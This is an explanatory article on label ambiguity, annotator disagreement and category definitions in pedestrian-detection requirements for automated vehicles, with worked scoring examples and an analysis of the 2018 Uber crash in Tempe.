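# Label ambiguity and annotator disagreement in perception requirements

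## Why a perception requirement needs reference labels

A perception system uses data from cameras, radar or lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) to determine which objects are around a machine, where they are and how they move. Automated vehicles depend on such systems, and a typical requirement for one is "Detect 93% of pedestrians within 80 m", which is close to a requirement for SMIRK, a research prototype of emergency braking for pedestrians. To check the requirement, testers compare the system's output with reference labels that people have given to the same recordings. Engineers often call these labels "ground truth". But people who label the same recording carefully still disagree about some of the objects in it. Label ambiguity is the part of that disagreement that more care would not remove, because neither the recording nor the labelling instructions determine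 the answer.

Testers cannot check the 93% requirement as it stands, because they need a list of the pedestrians present to calculate what percentage the system detected. To make that list, they first need recorded sensor data from the roads, weather and distances that the requirement covers. Annotators then go through the recordings, draw a tight rectangle (a bounding box) around each object and give it a class. They follow an annotation guideline, which contains written instructions on what to mark and which class to give it. *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2018) traces this chain from the road through the sensor to the human labeller, and from there to training and testing, and identifies sources of uncertainty all along it. The check also needs a rule for matching the system's boxes to the annotators' reference boxes,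 and a score.

### Five pedestrians, six detections

For example, a camera frame shows a city street, with everything in it closer than 80 m. Three people walk along the pavement, a fourth wheels a bicycle across the road, and a fifth stands behind a parked van with only their legs visible. A bus shelter carries a life-size poster of a man, and a shop window reflects one of the walkers. The annotator has marked the five people as pedestrians, but not the poster or the reflection. The system returns six pedestrian boxes, each with a confidence between 0 and 1.

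The usual matching rule uses intersection over union (IoU), the overlap of two boxes divided by the area they jointly cover. Suppose a reference box is 40 pixels wide and 100 high, and the system's box is the same size but 10 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 3,000 pixels and jointly cover 5,000, so the IoU is 0.6. At 15 pixels the IoU drops to about 0.45. *The EuroCity Persons Dataset* (Braun, Krebs and colleagues, 2018), which labels people in traffic scenes from 31 European cities, accepts a match only above 0.5. Under that rule, the five extra pixels turn a detected pedestrian into a missed one and add a false detection. Each reference box can have only one match, so if two detections fit the same person, the one with the higher confidence score counts and the other is a false detection.

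Here are the six detections in order of confidence. Recall is the share of the five reference pedestrians found so far, and precision is the share of detections so far that are correct.

| Confidence | Where the box lies | Result | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | first walker | match | 1.00 | 0.2 |
| 0.90 | second walker | match | 1.00 | 0.4 |
| 0.80 | poster | false detection | 0.67 | 0.4 |
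| 0.70 | third walker | match | 0.75 | 0.6 |
| 0.60 | first walker again | false detection | 0.60 | 0.6 |
| 0.40 | person wheeling the bicycle | match | 0.67 | 0.8 |

The miss rate is the share of reference objects that the system fails to detect. Here it is one in five, or 20%, because no detection matched the person behind the van, and the requirement allows only 7%. The miss rate also depends on the confidence threshold a box must meet to count as a detection. At a threshold of 0.5, the last detection no longer counts and the miss rate doubles to 40%. If a requirement gives a percentage without a threshold, or without a limit on false detections, a developer can lower the threshold until the system meets the percentage.

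Average precision (AP) avoids the choice of a threshold by covering all of them. Braun and colleagues take the best precision the system reaches at or above each of eleven recall levels (0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1) and average the eleven values. In the example, the best precision is 1.00 for the levels up to 0.4, 0.75 for the next two and 0.67 for the two after that. It is zero for 0.9 and 1.0 because the system never finds the fifth person. The average is 0.71, usually written as an AP of 71. Other versions compute the full area under the curve of precision against recall, or repeat the calculation at stricter IoU thresholds, so two AP figures are comparable only if they were calculated the same way. AP is also better suited to comparing detectors than to setting a safety requirement, because a vehicle on the road runs at a single threshold.

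The score can also change when the labels change and the system does not. An ignore region is an image area left out of scoring, where a detection counts neither for nor against the system. Braun and colleagues draw one where a person is under 20 pixels tall, where people in a group merge into each other, or where there is doubt that the object belongs to the class. Suppose the annotator had doubts about the poster and the legs and drew an ignore region over each. Four reference pedestrians would remain, and the system has found all four. The miss rate would fall from 20% to zero and AP would rise from 71 to 95, taking the system from a clear failure to a pass.

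The effect is real, though the example is small enough to exaggerate it. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, relabelled four widely used image collections and scored the same detectors against the old and new labels. Some scores changed by more than ten AP points.

### Labels that keep the disagreement

Unlike an ignore region, which excludes a doubtful object from the score, a soft label keeps the object and records the share of annotators who chose each class. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2025) made soft labels for the pedestrians in KITTI, a widely used set of driving recordings, by splitting the question "is it a pedestrian?" in two. Eleven people answered whether the object was a real human being, and eleven answered what it was doing: walking, running or standing; riding or driving; sitting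 or lying; or something else. Both questions also had a "can't solve" option. The soft label is the share for "real human" times the share for "walking, running or standing". Boxes with a lot of disagreement went to eleven more people for each question.

Suppose all eleven people take the person with the bicycle in the street frame for a real human, eight choose walking and three choose riding. The soft label is then 1 × 8/11, or about 0.73. If two of the eleven see a real human in the poster and ten see somebody walking or standing, its soft label is 2/11 × 10/11, or about 0.17. The separate fractions show that people disagree about what the person with the bicycle is doing and about whether the man on the poster is real.

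A soft label is an estimate, and it is rough when it comes from few votes. When the KITTI annotators answered the single question "is it a pedestrian?", eleven votes gave a 95% confidence interval 0.41 wide on average. Two questions and 22 votes narrowed it to 0.29.

Scoring against soft labels needs either a cut-off (for example, everything above 0.5 counts as a pedestrian) or a new score. The 2026 relabelling study proposes a score that keeps the structure of AP but replaces "correct or false" with the similarity between two sets of shares. If the annotators' answers are 0.73 pedestrian and 0.27 rider, and the system gives 0.90 and 0.10, the shares differ by 0.17 and the similarity is 0.83. Ordinary AP had almost no correlation (−0.02) with this distance between system and annotators, so a detector can score well on AP and still give one class high confidence where annotators disagree.

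### Four cases on which careful people differ

Annotators can disagree about how to label a person wheeling a bicycle. One may choose "pedestrian" because the person is on foot, while another chooses "cyclist" because the person and the bicycle move as one object. In Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. *Ambiguous Annotations* (Schwirten, Scholz and colleagues, 2024) discusses a narrower case, a cyclist waiting at a traffic light while still on the saddle. A common rule labels anyone with at least one foot on the ground a pedestrian, but an annotator can't apply it when the foot is hidden or too blurred to locate.

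When a poster shows a person, one annotator marks a human figure because the image shows one, while another marks printed paper because that is what is physically in the street. A third, seeing a single still frame taken from some distance, may mistake the figure for a man waiting for a bus.

One reason to leave out a reflection in a shop window is that the person reflected may already have their own box a few metres away. But the same pixels could also be somebody standing inside the shop, and an annotator who reads them that way will mark them. Braun and colleagues gave posters and reflections their own class and found them among the main sources of false detections for their best detector.

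When only a person's legs are visible behind a parked van, annotators can be fairly sure that somebody is there. They will be less sure whether the person is standing, sitting on a bumper or straddling a bicycle, and may be quite unsure where to draw the box. One annotator boxes only the legs, while another estimates the extent of the whole body, as the EuroCity annotators had to do. If the legs make up 40% of the person's height and the boxes are equally wide, the two boxes have an IoU of 0.4, which is below the 0.5 threshold even though the annotators agree completely about what they saw.

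### Slips, thin data and unfinished definitions

Conflicting labels alone do not show why annotators disagreed. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) argue from a review of 132 publications and ten interviews that the remedy depends on the cause. They call a disagreement an *error* when an annotator did not follow the instructions, an *impossibility* when the data do not contain enough information to determine the label, and an *ambiguity* when the instructions are not specific enough to determine it. Czarnecki and Salay had earlier drawn much the same distinctions for driving, where labellers may make mistakes, the scene or sensor may show too little, or people may interpret a concept differently.

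Harvey and colleagues add two more sources of disagreement, the annotator's values and identity. These matter less when the task is to find people in a street, but they still have some influence. For example, one guideline mentioned in the interviews described below required annotators to mark the "relevant" pedestrians without defining "relevant".

Any of the four cases can go wrong in any of these ways. An annotator at the end of a long shift may slip and overlook the legs behind the van, although the guideline clearly includes them. If the person with the bicycle is 70 m away at dusk, the image may not show whether they are walking or riding, and rewording the guideline cannot resolve that. In bright daylight at 10 m, everyone can see that the person is pushing the bicycle, so if annotators still disagree, the guideline lacks a rule for which class such a person belongs to.

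Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 experts at six companies and four research institutes in Europe for *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development*. The interviewees described fatigue, guidelines that at first gave no rule for poor visibility, and uncertainty about whether to mark a pedestrian on a scooter. Such interviews show that these problems occur, but not how often.

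What the requirement's owner should do next depends on the cause. Slips can be corrected. A second look finds the legs, the reference list gains a pedestrian, and the miss rate becomes more accurate. Missing evidence can sometimes be supplied. Schwirten and colleagues point out that following a person through an image sequence could settle cases that one frame leaves open, although public datasets seldom include such data. Where no further data exist, testers have to choose between an ignore region, a soft label and a guess. Looking again can't close a gap in the definition, so somebody has to decide whether a person wheeling a bicycle is a pedestrian. That decision changes what the 93% is a percentage of. If the annotator in the example had put that person among the riders, four pedestrians would remain, the system would have missed one of them, and the miss rate would be 25% instead of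 20%.

Confusing the causes of disagreement can lead to the wrong response. Harvey and colleagues cite research on annotation managers who treated all low agreement as error, rejected the work of large numbers of annotators and refused to pay them. If the instructions were unclear, the next group of annotators will disagree just as much. High agreement can also be misleading, because eleven people who follow the same poor instruction and mark the poster as a pedestrian agree perfectly.

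### Why examples stand in for a definition

A written definition of "pedestrian" is not enough for a program to label an image. Czarnecki and Salay define a pedestrian as a person within a road who is neither a vehicle occupant nor a rider. This settles the case of a person pictured on a poster, and probably that of a person wheeling a bicycle. It does not settle whether a cyclist waiting on the saddle is a rider at that moment, and it does not specify which arrangements of pixels are persons.

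Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, show the difficulty of closing that last gap with logic. A *sufficient* condition picks out only things that are certainly pedestrians. Their example is an object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, properly connected and standing upright. It excludes a person in a wheelchair, a person with one arm, and a person whose head is hidden behind something. A *necessary* condition holds for every pedestrian. "Less than 8 feet tall" is very nearly one, but it also holds for dustbins. Many objects meet the necessary condition but not the sufficient one, and the two conditions don't settle whether these are pedestrians. The sufficient condition also defines "pedestrian" in terms of "leg", "torso" and "head", which a program would need defined in pixels too. Salay and Czarnecki call this the grounding problem.

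This gap matters to safety engineers because ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, assumes that developers can state a component's safety requirements completely and check each step of the design against them. Salay and Czarnecki reviewed the verification and testing methods in the software part of the standard and estimated that only about half remain usable without a specification, even for a component whose inner workings engineers can understand. They argue that labelled examples cannot replace a specification, which covers every possible input, because a set of examples is finite and may not be representative.

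Developers nevertheless have to rely on examples, which work as well as they do because people can recognise pedestrians without a definition. Salay and Czarnecki remark that everyone is an expert on the subject. For the three walkers on the pavement, an annotator's judgement is an adequate standard. Salay and Czarnecki therefore propose writing down whatever partial conditions one can and adding explicit requirements on the data.

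The guideline covers the cases in between one by one, and it cannot grow without limit. Schwirten and colleagues argue that no finite set of rules covers every situation, and that a longer guide produces new errors once annotators can no longer remember it all. One of the experts whom Saeeda and colleagues interviewed made the same complaint about 140-page guidelines. A new rule for the cyclist with the hidden foot will end some disagreements over definition, but it will also cause a few extra slips elsewhere in the data.

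## The changing object class in the 2018 Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car, a Volvo XC90, struck Elaine Herzberg, 49, at 39 mph as she walked across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, pushing a bicycle at her left side. She died at the scene. The car was driving itself with a system that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was still developing, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The street lights were on, and the nearest crosswalk was 380 feet (116 m) further north.

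The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software then repeatedly changed its classification of her and never settled on "pedestrian". The record gives only limited support to reading the crash as a case of label ambiguity. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents without assigning legal blame, reconstructed the sequence from the car's data. It published the results in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) and in a supporting document, the *Vehicle Automation Report*.

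### The last six seconds

The car had a lidar on its roof, eight radars and a ring of cameras. The software combined their data and gave each object one of four classes: vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other", meaning unknown. It then predicted the object's path. The table follows the NTSB's timeline, which shortens "bicyclist" to "bicycle". Each class and path applies until a later row changes it.

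| Seconds to impact | Class | Predicted path | System action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle (radar) | none | detects her and estimates her speed |
| 5.2 | other (lidar) | static | treats her as a new object, without history or speed |
| 4.2 | vehicle | static | drops the history |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the left lane, beside the car | uses the history since the last change |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and other | alternates between static and left lane | drops the history at each change |
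| 2.6 | bicycle | static | drops the history |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the left lane | uses the history since the last change |
| 1.5 | other | static, partly in the car's path | plans to steer round her to the right |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane, fully in its path | steering plan no longer possible; suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane, fully in its path | ends suppression, sounds an alert, plans a gradual slowdown |
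| 0.02 | – | – | operator takes the wheel, which disengages the system |

The car slowed from about 44 to 39 mph during this time, mainly for a right turn at the next junction. The plan to slow for Herzberg came 0.2 seconds before impact, and the data do not show whether that slowdown had begun when the operator took the wheel.

### How each change of class discarded her movement

The software predicted an object's path from its goal and its tracking history, the list of positions where the sensors had already found it. The goal depended on the object's class. For example, the software generally gave a vehicle in a travel lane the goal of continuing along that lane with the traffic.

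When an object's class changed, the software stopped using its earlier positions to predict its path. A "vehicle" that became "other" therefore had no direction of travel in the prediction. The software also assigned no goal to objects classed as "other", so it treated them as standing still and ignored them as obstacles unless they were directly in the car's path.

According to the NTSB, Herzberg had just entered the left through lane 3.9 seconds before impact, and at 1.5 seconds she was partly in the car's lane. The left lane was 13.6 feet (4.1 m) wide, so she crossed it in roughly 2.4 seconds, at a brisk walking pace. A plot of her positions would have shown a line across the road, but the software kept discarding the earlier part of that line. During the second or so when her classification alternated between "vehicle" and "other", it could never build up more than a short stretch.

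The lost history does not fully explain the wrong predictions. From 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before impact the class remained "bicycle", so about a second of history built up, yet the software still predicted that the bicycle would travel along the left lane. Even at 1.2 seconds, when the software detected an emergency, it predicted a bicycle travelling in the car's lane, not a person crossing it. The lane-following goal seems to have outweighed the sideways movement, but this is an inference from the outputs, as the NTSB cautions that path prediction relied on more factors than the timeline lists.

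The software assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, although it might predict a path from their observed speed as long as it classified them continually as pedestrians. Classifying Herzberg correctly in scattered frames would therefore have done little to help her.

The sources disagree about why the system never classified the victim as a pedestrian. In its factual account, the NTSB attributes this to her crossing where there was no crosswalk. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* likewise reported that the software could classify people as pedestrians only near a crosswalk. But in its later analysis, the NTSB writes that the system could identify pedestrians but could not assign them the goal of crossing midblock. The analysis fits the design better, since the rule about observed speed would be pointless if no one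 away from a crosswalk could be classified as a pedestrian. If the analysis is right, the lack of a crosswalk explains why the system did not assign her that goal, but not why it misclassified her.

### One second without braking

Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. When the software detected an emergency, it suppressed braking for one second. Uber added this pause because it was concerned that false alarms would cause violent, unnecessary manoeuvres. During the pause, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator could also take over, but the software did not alert them when the pause began.

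After the pause, the software braked up to its limits if that would still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, without braking hard to reduce the force of the impact. So in Herzberg's case, it sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before the car hit her.

By a rough calculation, if the software had braked as soon as it recognised the emergency, within the limits then in force, it would have slowed the car from 43 mph by only about 8 mph before impact. At 3.9 seconds before impact, when the car was 243 feet (74 m) away, steady braking at about 2.6 m/s², well under half the permitted maximum, would have stopped it in time. The suppression made the situation worse, but most of the chance to stop gently had already passed while the software was predicting that the pedestrian would stay out of the car's path.

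The Volvo had its own collision warning and automatic braking, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists. Uber's system switched them off whenever it was driving, because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. Its automatic braking avoided her in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, which makes the braking look more effective, but a physical test supports the result. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, sent a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle across the path of a standard XC90. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed substantially before hitting it.

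### What the NTSB blamed

The NTSB identified the operator's distraction as the probable cause. Her phone had been streaming a television show, and while the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down toward the phone. She looked down about 6 seconds before impact and back up about 1 second before. The investigators estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to start a response that prevented the crash.

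The NTSB's contributing factors included Uber's inadequate risk assessment, its ineffective oversight of operators, and its failure to guard against complacency, people's tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. Uber had cut the operators in each car from two to one about five months earlier, and it seldom reviewed recordings from the cameras that faced them. The NTSB also listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

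The NTSB addressed classification in its findings. It found that Uber had not adequately managed the foreseeable risk from its system's limitations, including its inability to classify Herzberg correctly and predict her path. This implies that a developmental system will misclassify things, and that its developer must arrange for someone or something else to catch the errors. The agency's six recommendations call for safety plans, government review of those plans and a safety management system at Uber, but none deals with classification. Prosecutors said in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable (Ryan et al., 2024, *What's my role?*).

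The changing object class contributed to Herzberg's death but was not its only cause. An attentive operator, Volvo's own braking system or a different rule for handling the object's tracking history could each have prevented the crash.

### What Uber changed, and the replay

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash. It resumed on 20 December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph and with two operators in the car. Volvo's warning and braking systems stayed on during the new tests, after Uber moved its own radars to another frequency. The software no longer suppressed braking, and it braked hard even when that could only reduce the severity of an impact. It could also increase deceleration at up to 20 m/s³, compared with 5 m/s³ before.

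After two changes to prediction, the software kept an object's earlier positions when its class changed, and it could assign the goal of crossing the road to a pedestrian who was not at a crosswalk.

Uber then ran a September 2018 version of the software on the sensor data from the crash. According to the NTSB's factual report, Uber said that this version correctly classified Herzberg as a pedestrian when she was about 88 m away, 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact. It predicted that she would cross into the car's path and began braking more than 4 seconds before that time, which would have prevented the crash.

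The replay is encouraging but limited evidence. Uber ran it and reported the outcome itself, on a scene its engineers already knew well. The new version also contained other changes and got the class right, so the replay can't show whether keeping the history would have been enough if the class had kept changing, which is what the owner of a requirement would most like to know. The NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* notes that another developer has since acquired Uber's self-driving group.

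### Was the label ever in doubt?

Herzberg was on foot beside the bicycle. Under the common labeling rule that a person with a foot on the ground is a pedestrian, she was unambiguously a pedestrian, and the system misclassified her.

Ambiguity in the category could account for at most a quarter of the 4.4 seconds between the first detection and the start of the emergency. The rule is a convention, and another guideline might count a person with a bicycle as a cyclist, but the software classified the woman as "bicycle" for only 1.1 seconds. For the remaining 3.3 seconds, it classified her as "vehicle" or "other". No sensible guideline makes a woman pushing a bicycle a vehicle, and "other" doesn't specify a class of road user.

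A stronger objection is that someone labelling a single camera frame from 4 seconds before impact would have found nobody to mark. The forward camera shows Herzberg only from about 2 seconds before impact, beginning with her shoes and then her bicycle's wheel rims. *Enabling Pedestrian Safety using Computer Vision Techniques* (2018) cites an Intel study in which the company's Mobileye system detected her one second before the crash, which is consistent with a scene that was hard to read from images.

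But more was visible than the camera recording shows. NTSB investigators who went to the site at the same hour found visibility considerably better than in the video. In a police re-enactment, an officer driving towards a colleague with a bicycle could see the colleague from 637 feet (194 m), although the officer was driving at only 5 mph and knew what to look for. The lidar and radar had also detected an object well before the camera showed one. An annotator with all the sensor data and the following seconds of the recording could label the pedestrian with confidence. She was therefore a hard but determinate case, because her class was difficult to label early on but had one correct answer that careful work could find.

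### Which requirement would have caught the fault

A requirement on class accuracy would probably have missed the fault. At 44 mph, 80 m is about four seconds of driving, so Herzberg would have counted as a missed pedestrian under "Detect 93% of pedestrians within 80 m". But if a test set contained 1,000 pedestrians, ten of them pushing bicycles, a system that missed all ten would lose only one percentage point. A separate figure for people pushing bicycles at night would have exposed the weakness, if somebody had thought to ask for it and collected the recordings.

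Correct classification doesn't guarantee a correct response. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* describes a 2023 crash in which a Cruise robotaxi detected a pedestrian in its lane but kept accelerating.

*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) reports that later in the same crash, the car lost track of the pedestrian and moved off with her trapped, although its recent data indicated that it had probably hit a pedestrian.

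A stability requirement comes closer to the Tempe fault. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022) uses the crash as a motivating example and proposes that the system must assign a new object a class within one second and keep that class until the object disappears. In the Tempe data, the change from "other" to "vehicle" at 4.2 seconds before impact breaks this rule. Testers can check the rule without a reference label for the class, so they could run the check on ordinary driving logs, and Uber's fleet had travelled the route about 50,000 times.

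Uber's software treated a reclassified object as new. If testers rely on the software's own list of objects, the system passes, because each "new" object receives a class at once and keeps it until it "disappears". Testers therefore need an independent record of which detections belong to the same thing, which annotators can supply without agreeing on what the thing is. The same paper suggests relaxing the rule so that the class need only be right in four frames out of five. Testers would then need a reference label again to judge whether the class is right, and in Uber's design a single wrong frame in five would still have erased the object's history each time.

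Software can also meet the stability rule with the wrong class. If it had classified Herzberg as "other" throughout, it would have predicted that she was standing still. The more useful rule requires the track, the system's record of one object over time, to keep past positions when the class changes. Uber adopted this rule after the crash. It addresses the fault directly but does not ensure that the software uses the positions well. The software may not have done so during the second when the class stayed "bicycle".

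A requirement on the vehicle's response would cover all of these faults. It could state that, without operator intervention, a car travelling at 45 mph at night must stop for a person crossing midblock pushing a bicycle. Testers could judge the result without labelling any frames, whether the failure lay in the class, the history, the goal or the braking. Such a test covers only the scenes somebody stages, but this scene was foreseeable. Operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalking pedestrians, and Uber already used motorised dummies on a closed course to train operators for such encounters. It could have tested the automated system with the same dummies. The dummy would have needed a bicycle, though, because software that consistently classified a lone walker as a pedestrian might have predicted the path from the walker's speed and passed the test.

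## Writing the category definitions that annotators follow

Herzberg was a pedestrian under a common labelling rule, but the annotators of some driving datasets would have labelled her a cyclist. A requirement to detect 93% of pedestrians depends on the annotators' definition, even if it never mentions a guideline, because that definition determines who is on the reference list.

Suppose the test recordings contain 1,000 people on foot without bicycles, of whom the system detects 940, and 40 people wheeling bicycles, of whom it detects 20 as pedestrians. If the guideline counts the people with bicycles as cyclists, the system has found 94% of the pedestrians and meets the requirement. If it counts them as pedestrians, the same software on the same recordings has found 960 of 1,040, or 92.3%, and fails.

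The person who wrote a requirement may have had no say in the category definitions. For nuScenes, a widely used driving dataset from the vehicle-technology company Aptiv, the annotation supplier Scale reports that it chose the classes and wrote the annotators' instructions. Such instructions are seldom public. *AutoExpert* (Ma, Hua and Kong, 2025) reports that, of the established driving datasets with lidar, only nuScenes and PandaSet have released their official annotation guidelines, while the others have published explanations for users.

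The categories used for scoring can differ from those that annotators label. A table in the supplement to *nuScenes* (2020) maps each annotated class either to a class that counts in the score or to "void". Ambulances and animals are void, so missing every ambulance doesn't lower a detector's score. The owner of a requirement therefore has to read the scoring table as well as the annotation guideline.

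### The one-foot rule

Guidelines often start by classifying people by what they are doing. Someone walking or standing is a pedestrian, and someone riding a bicycle, motorcycle or scooter is a rider. Schwirten and colleagues explain that these definitions already cover a person wheeling a bicycle, who is walking and is therefore a pedestrian. They don't cover a cyclist waiting on the saddle, who is neither walking nor riding, so the one-foot rule counts anyone with a foot on the ground as a pedestrian.

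Schwirten and colleagues show six images to illustrate the limits of the rule. The first two are easy to label, since one shows a person with a bicycle and one foot clearly on the ground, and the other shows a rider with both feet on the vehicle. In the third, the foot that determines the label is on the ground but barely visible, and in the fourth, nobody can tell whether the left foot touches the ground. The fifth shows somebody who could be riding a bicycle or pushing it. In the sixth, it is impossible to tell whether the person is on a bicycle or scooter at all.

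Better wording would not help with the last four images, because they do not show the details the rule depends on. The guideline can only prescribe a default, such as "rider" unless both legs are visible. Annotators will then agree more often, but their labels will not be more accurate. Under that default, a person wheeling a bicycle behind a parked car is labeled a rider and left out of the pedestrian count, although people half hidden by parked cars are among those an emergency braking system most needs to detect.

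The rule also lets the same person's correct class change over time. A cyclist who stops at a light and puts a foot down becomes a pedestrian, then becomes a rider again on setting off. A system that meets the stability requirement discussed for the Tempe crash, and keeps one class for each object until it disappears, will not match these labels part of the time. The problem is worse for kick scooters, whose riders put a foot on the ground at every push. An annotator who applied the rule literally to each frame would switch the class every second or so.

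Other datasets separate pedestrians from riders differently. In *InfraParis* (2023), the "person" class includes people who push a bicycle and people who stand beside one with both legs on the same side of it. A cyclist waiting astride a bicycle with one foot on the ground does not meet that description and seems to fit the "rider" class better, which is defined as a human using a device to travel a distance. Under the one-foot rule, the same cyclist is a pedestrian. Annotators need to see the legs to apply either rule, but under the InfraParis rule the label does not change when the cyclist puts a foot down.

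*SemanticKITTI* (2019), a dataset of labelled lidar scans, defines a "bicyclist" as anyone riding a bicycle or standing within arm's reach of one, because a single scan has too few points to separate a person from the vehicle they are riding. This is sensible given the sensor, but it means that someone chatting beside a parked bicycle is labelled a bicyclist, which matters to anyone who uses these labels to test pedestrian detection.

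### The same street under different guidelines

The robotaxi company Waymo publishes labelling rules with its open dataset. Vats, Rathee and Davis (2025), in *Guideline-Consistent Segmentation via Multi-Agent Refinement*, reproduce eleven rules for pedestrians and call them the official guidelines. Waymo also explains that its boxes in camera images cover only the visible part of an object. A newer dataset, *DrivIng* (2026), has twelve classes, most with attributes that record further details. The table compares these with the datasets already mentioned.

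| Case | One treatment | A different treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Person wheeling a bicycle | Waymo: pedestrian, with the bicycle outside the label. *InfraParis*: person | *SemanticKITTI*: bicyclist. *DrivIng*: cyclist, with the attribute "pushing" |
| Person on a kick scooter | Waymo: pedestrian, one label for person and scooter | EuroCity Persons: rider, with a second box for the scooter |
| Seated person | *InfraParis*: person, if on the ground, a bench or a chair. *DrivIng*: pedestrian, "sitting" | EuroCity Persons: rider, if in a wheelchair |
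| Poster | Waymo: no label (the same goes for statues) | EuroCity Persons: separate class |
| Reflection | Waymo: no label | EuroCity Persons: same class as posters |
| Heavy occlusion | Waymo: label if partly visible and recognisable; box round the visible part | EuroCity Persons: box round the estimated full body, plus the degree of occlusion |
| Group | Waymo: separate labels for people who overlap | EuroCity Persons: ignore region where annotators cannot tell people apart |
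| Doubtful object | Waymo: no label | EuroCity Persons: ignore region |

A detector may draw a tight box round a person wheeling a bicycle and classify the person as a pedestrian. This detection is correct under Waymo's rules, but under the *DrivIng* classes it counts as a false pedestrian and a missed cyclist. Neither dataset contains a label error, because the annotators of each followed their own guideline.

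Renaming the classes does not always make two datasets comparable, because the boxes may also be drawn differently. For example, a scooter rider seen from the side might take up 0.55 m of the scooter's 1.1 m length and be 1.75 m tall, or 1.85 m with the platform. A box around the person alone, as in the EuroCity labels, has an IoU of about 0.47 with a box around the person and scooter together, as in Waymo's. At the usual threshold of 0.5, a detector that perfectly matched one dataset's boxes would be scored as missing every such rider in the other.

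The rules for doubtful objects affect the score most directly. Waymo's annotators leave out anything they cannot recognise as a pedestrian from the camera image, so if the system reports a person there, it counts as a false detection even if a person was present. Braun and colleagues use ignore regions, where a detection does not affect the score. Applied to the Tempe recording, Waymo's rule would leave Herzberg off the reference list until about two seconds before impact, when the forward camera first shows her shoes. A system would not be penalised for missing her before then, and might be penalised for finding her by lidar. An owner who wants early detection at night should not adopt that rule unchanged.

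Some rules work well because they avoid a hard question. The shortened rules that Vats and colleagues give their software exclude both reflections and people indoors, so nobody has to decide whether a figure in a shop window is a reflection or a person inside.

A category definition that matters a great deal to some people may have little effect on a headline figure. Wheelchair users, for example, are riders in the EuroCity labels and a kind of pedestrian in nuScenes. The *data card nuScenes* lists 503 boxes for them out of about 222,000 in all the pedestrian categories, or 0.2%. Moving them from one class to the other, or missing every one of them, would hardly change a detection rate for all pedestrians.

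It helps to record a person's activity separately from their class. *CAR* (2021) adds such attributes to the people in Cityscapes, a well-known set of street images. Annotators record whether each person is sitting, standing, walking or riding, whether they are using a vehicle, and whether they are pushing or dragging something. The owner of a requirement can then count people who push bicycles as pedestrians or leave them out, without relabeling the images. The "pushing" attribute in *DrivIng* allows the same regrouping. However, annotators must answer several more questions per person, and they can get each one wrong or find it unanswerable.

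Liu, Yurtsever and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Autonomous Driving Datasets*, review 265 datasets and argue for a standard annotation pipeline. This would make it easier to find out which rules applied, but the rules would still differ, since lidar and camera datasets have good reasons to define a cyclist differently.

### Drafting and revising the guideline

Nobody can foresee every difficult case, so a guideline needs trial and revision. The six steps below combine the advice of Schwirten and colleagues with the recommendations in *Dataset Definition Standard (DDS)* (Cappi, Chapdelaine and colleagues, 2020). A French working group on certification, with members from the rail, aviation and car industries, wrote the latter.

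1. Draft the definitions from what the machine has to do. If the vehicle must expect a person wheeling a bicycle to cross at walking pace, that is a reason to put them with pedestrians. The draft should answer every row of the table above, including what to do when in doubt. Cappi and colleagues recommend that experts in the field define and validate the instructions.

2. Have several annotators label the same trial set independently. A random sample is not enough. If wheelchair users are as rare as in nuScenes, a random sample of 500 pedestrian boxes has about one chance in three of containing none at all, and the chance is higher if the boxes come from consecutive frames of the same few people. Somebody has to look for the rare cases and put them in.

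3. Collect the objects on which the answers differ and sort them by cause. Schwirten and colleagues advise inspecting examples at several levels of disagreement, which they measure with an ambiguity score. If annotators disagree on an object whose label seems obvious, the instructions may need changing. If the image is too dark to show the feet, they need a default or an ignore region.

4. Decide each open case and write down the reason. The decision belongs to the owner of the requirement. An annotation supplier can propose an answer but does not carry the consequences on the road.

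5. Add example images for each decision, with a clear case on either side of the line and one close to it. The example should show the finished label. The nuScenes guidelines describe each class in words with a few pictures, but Ma and colleagues point out that they contain no examples of the three-dimensional boxes that annotators have to draw.

6. Give the guideline a version number and store that number with every label. When a rule changes, search for the labels that it affects and redo them, or mark them as belonging to the old version. Otherwise a label that was right in March becomes an error in June without anybody noticing. The requirement can then refer to "pedestrians as defined in version 4".

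After the sixth step, the process repeats from the second step with a new trial set. It can stop when the remaining disagreements come from annotators' slips or missing evidence, because more rules will not remove them.

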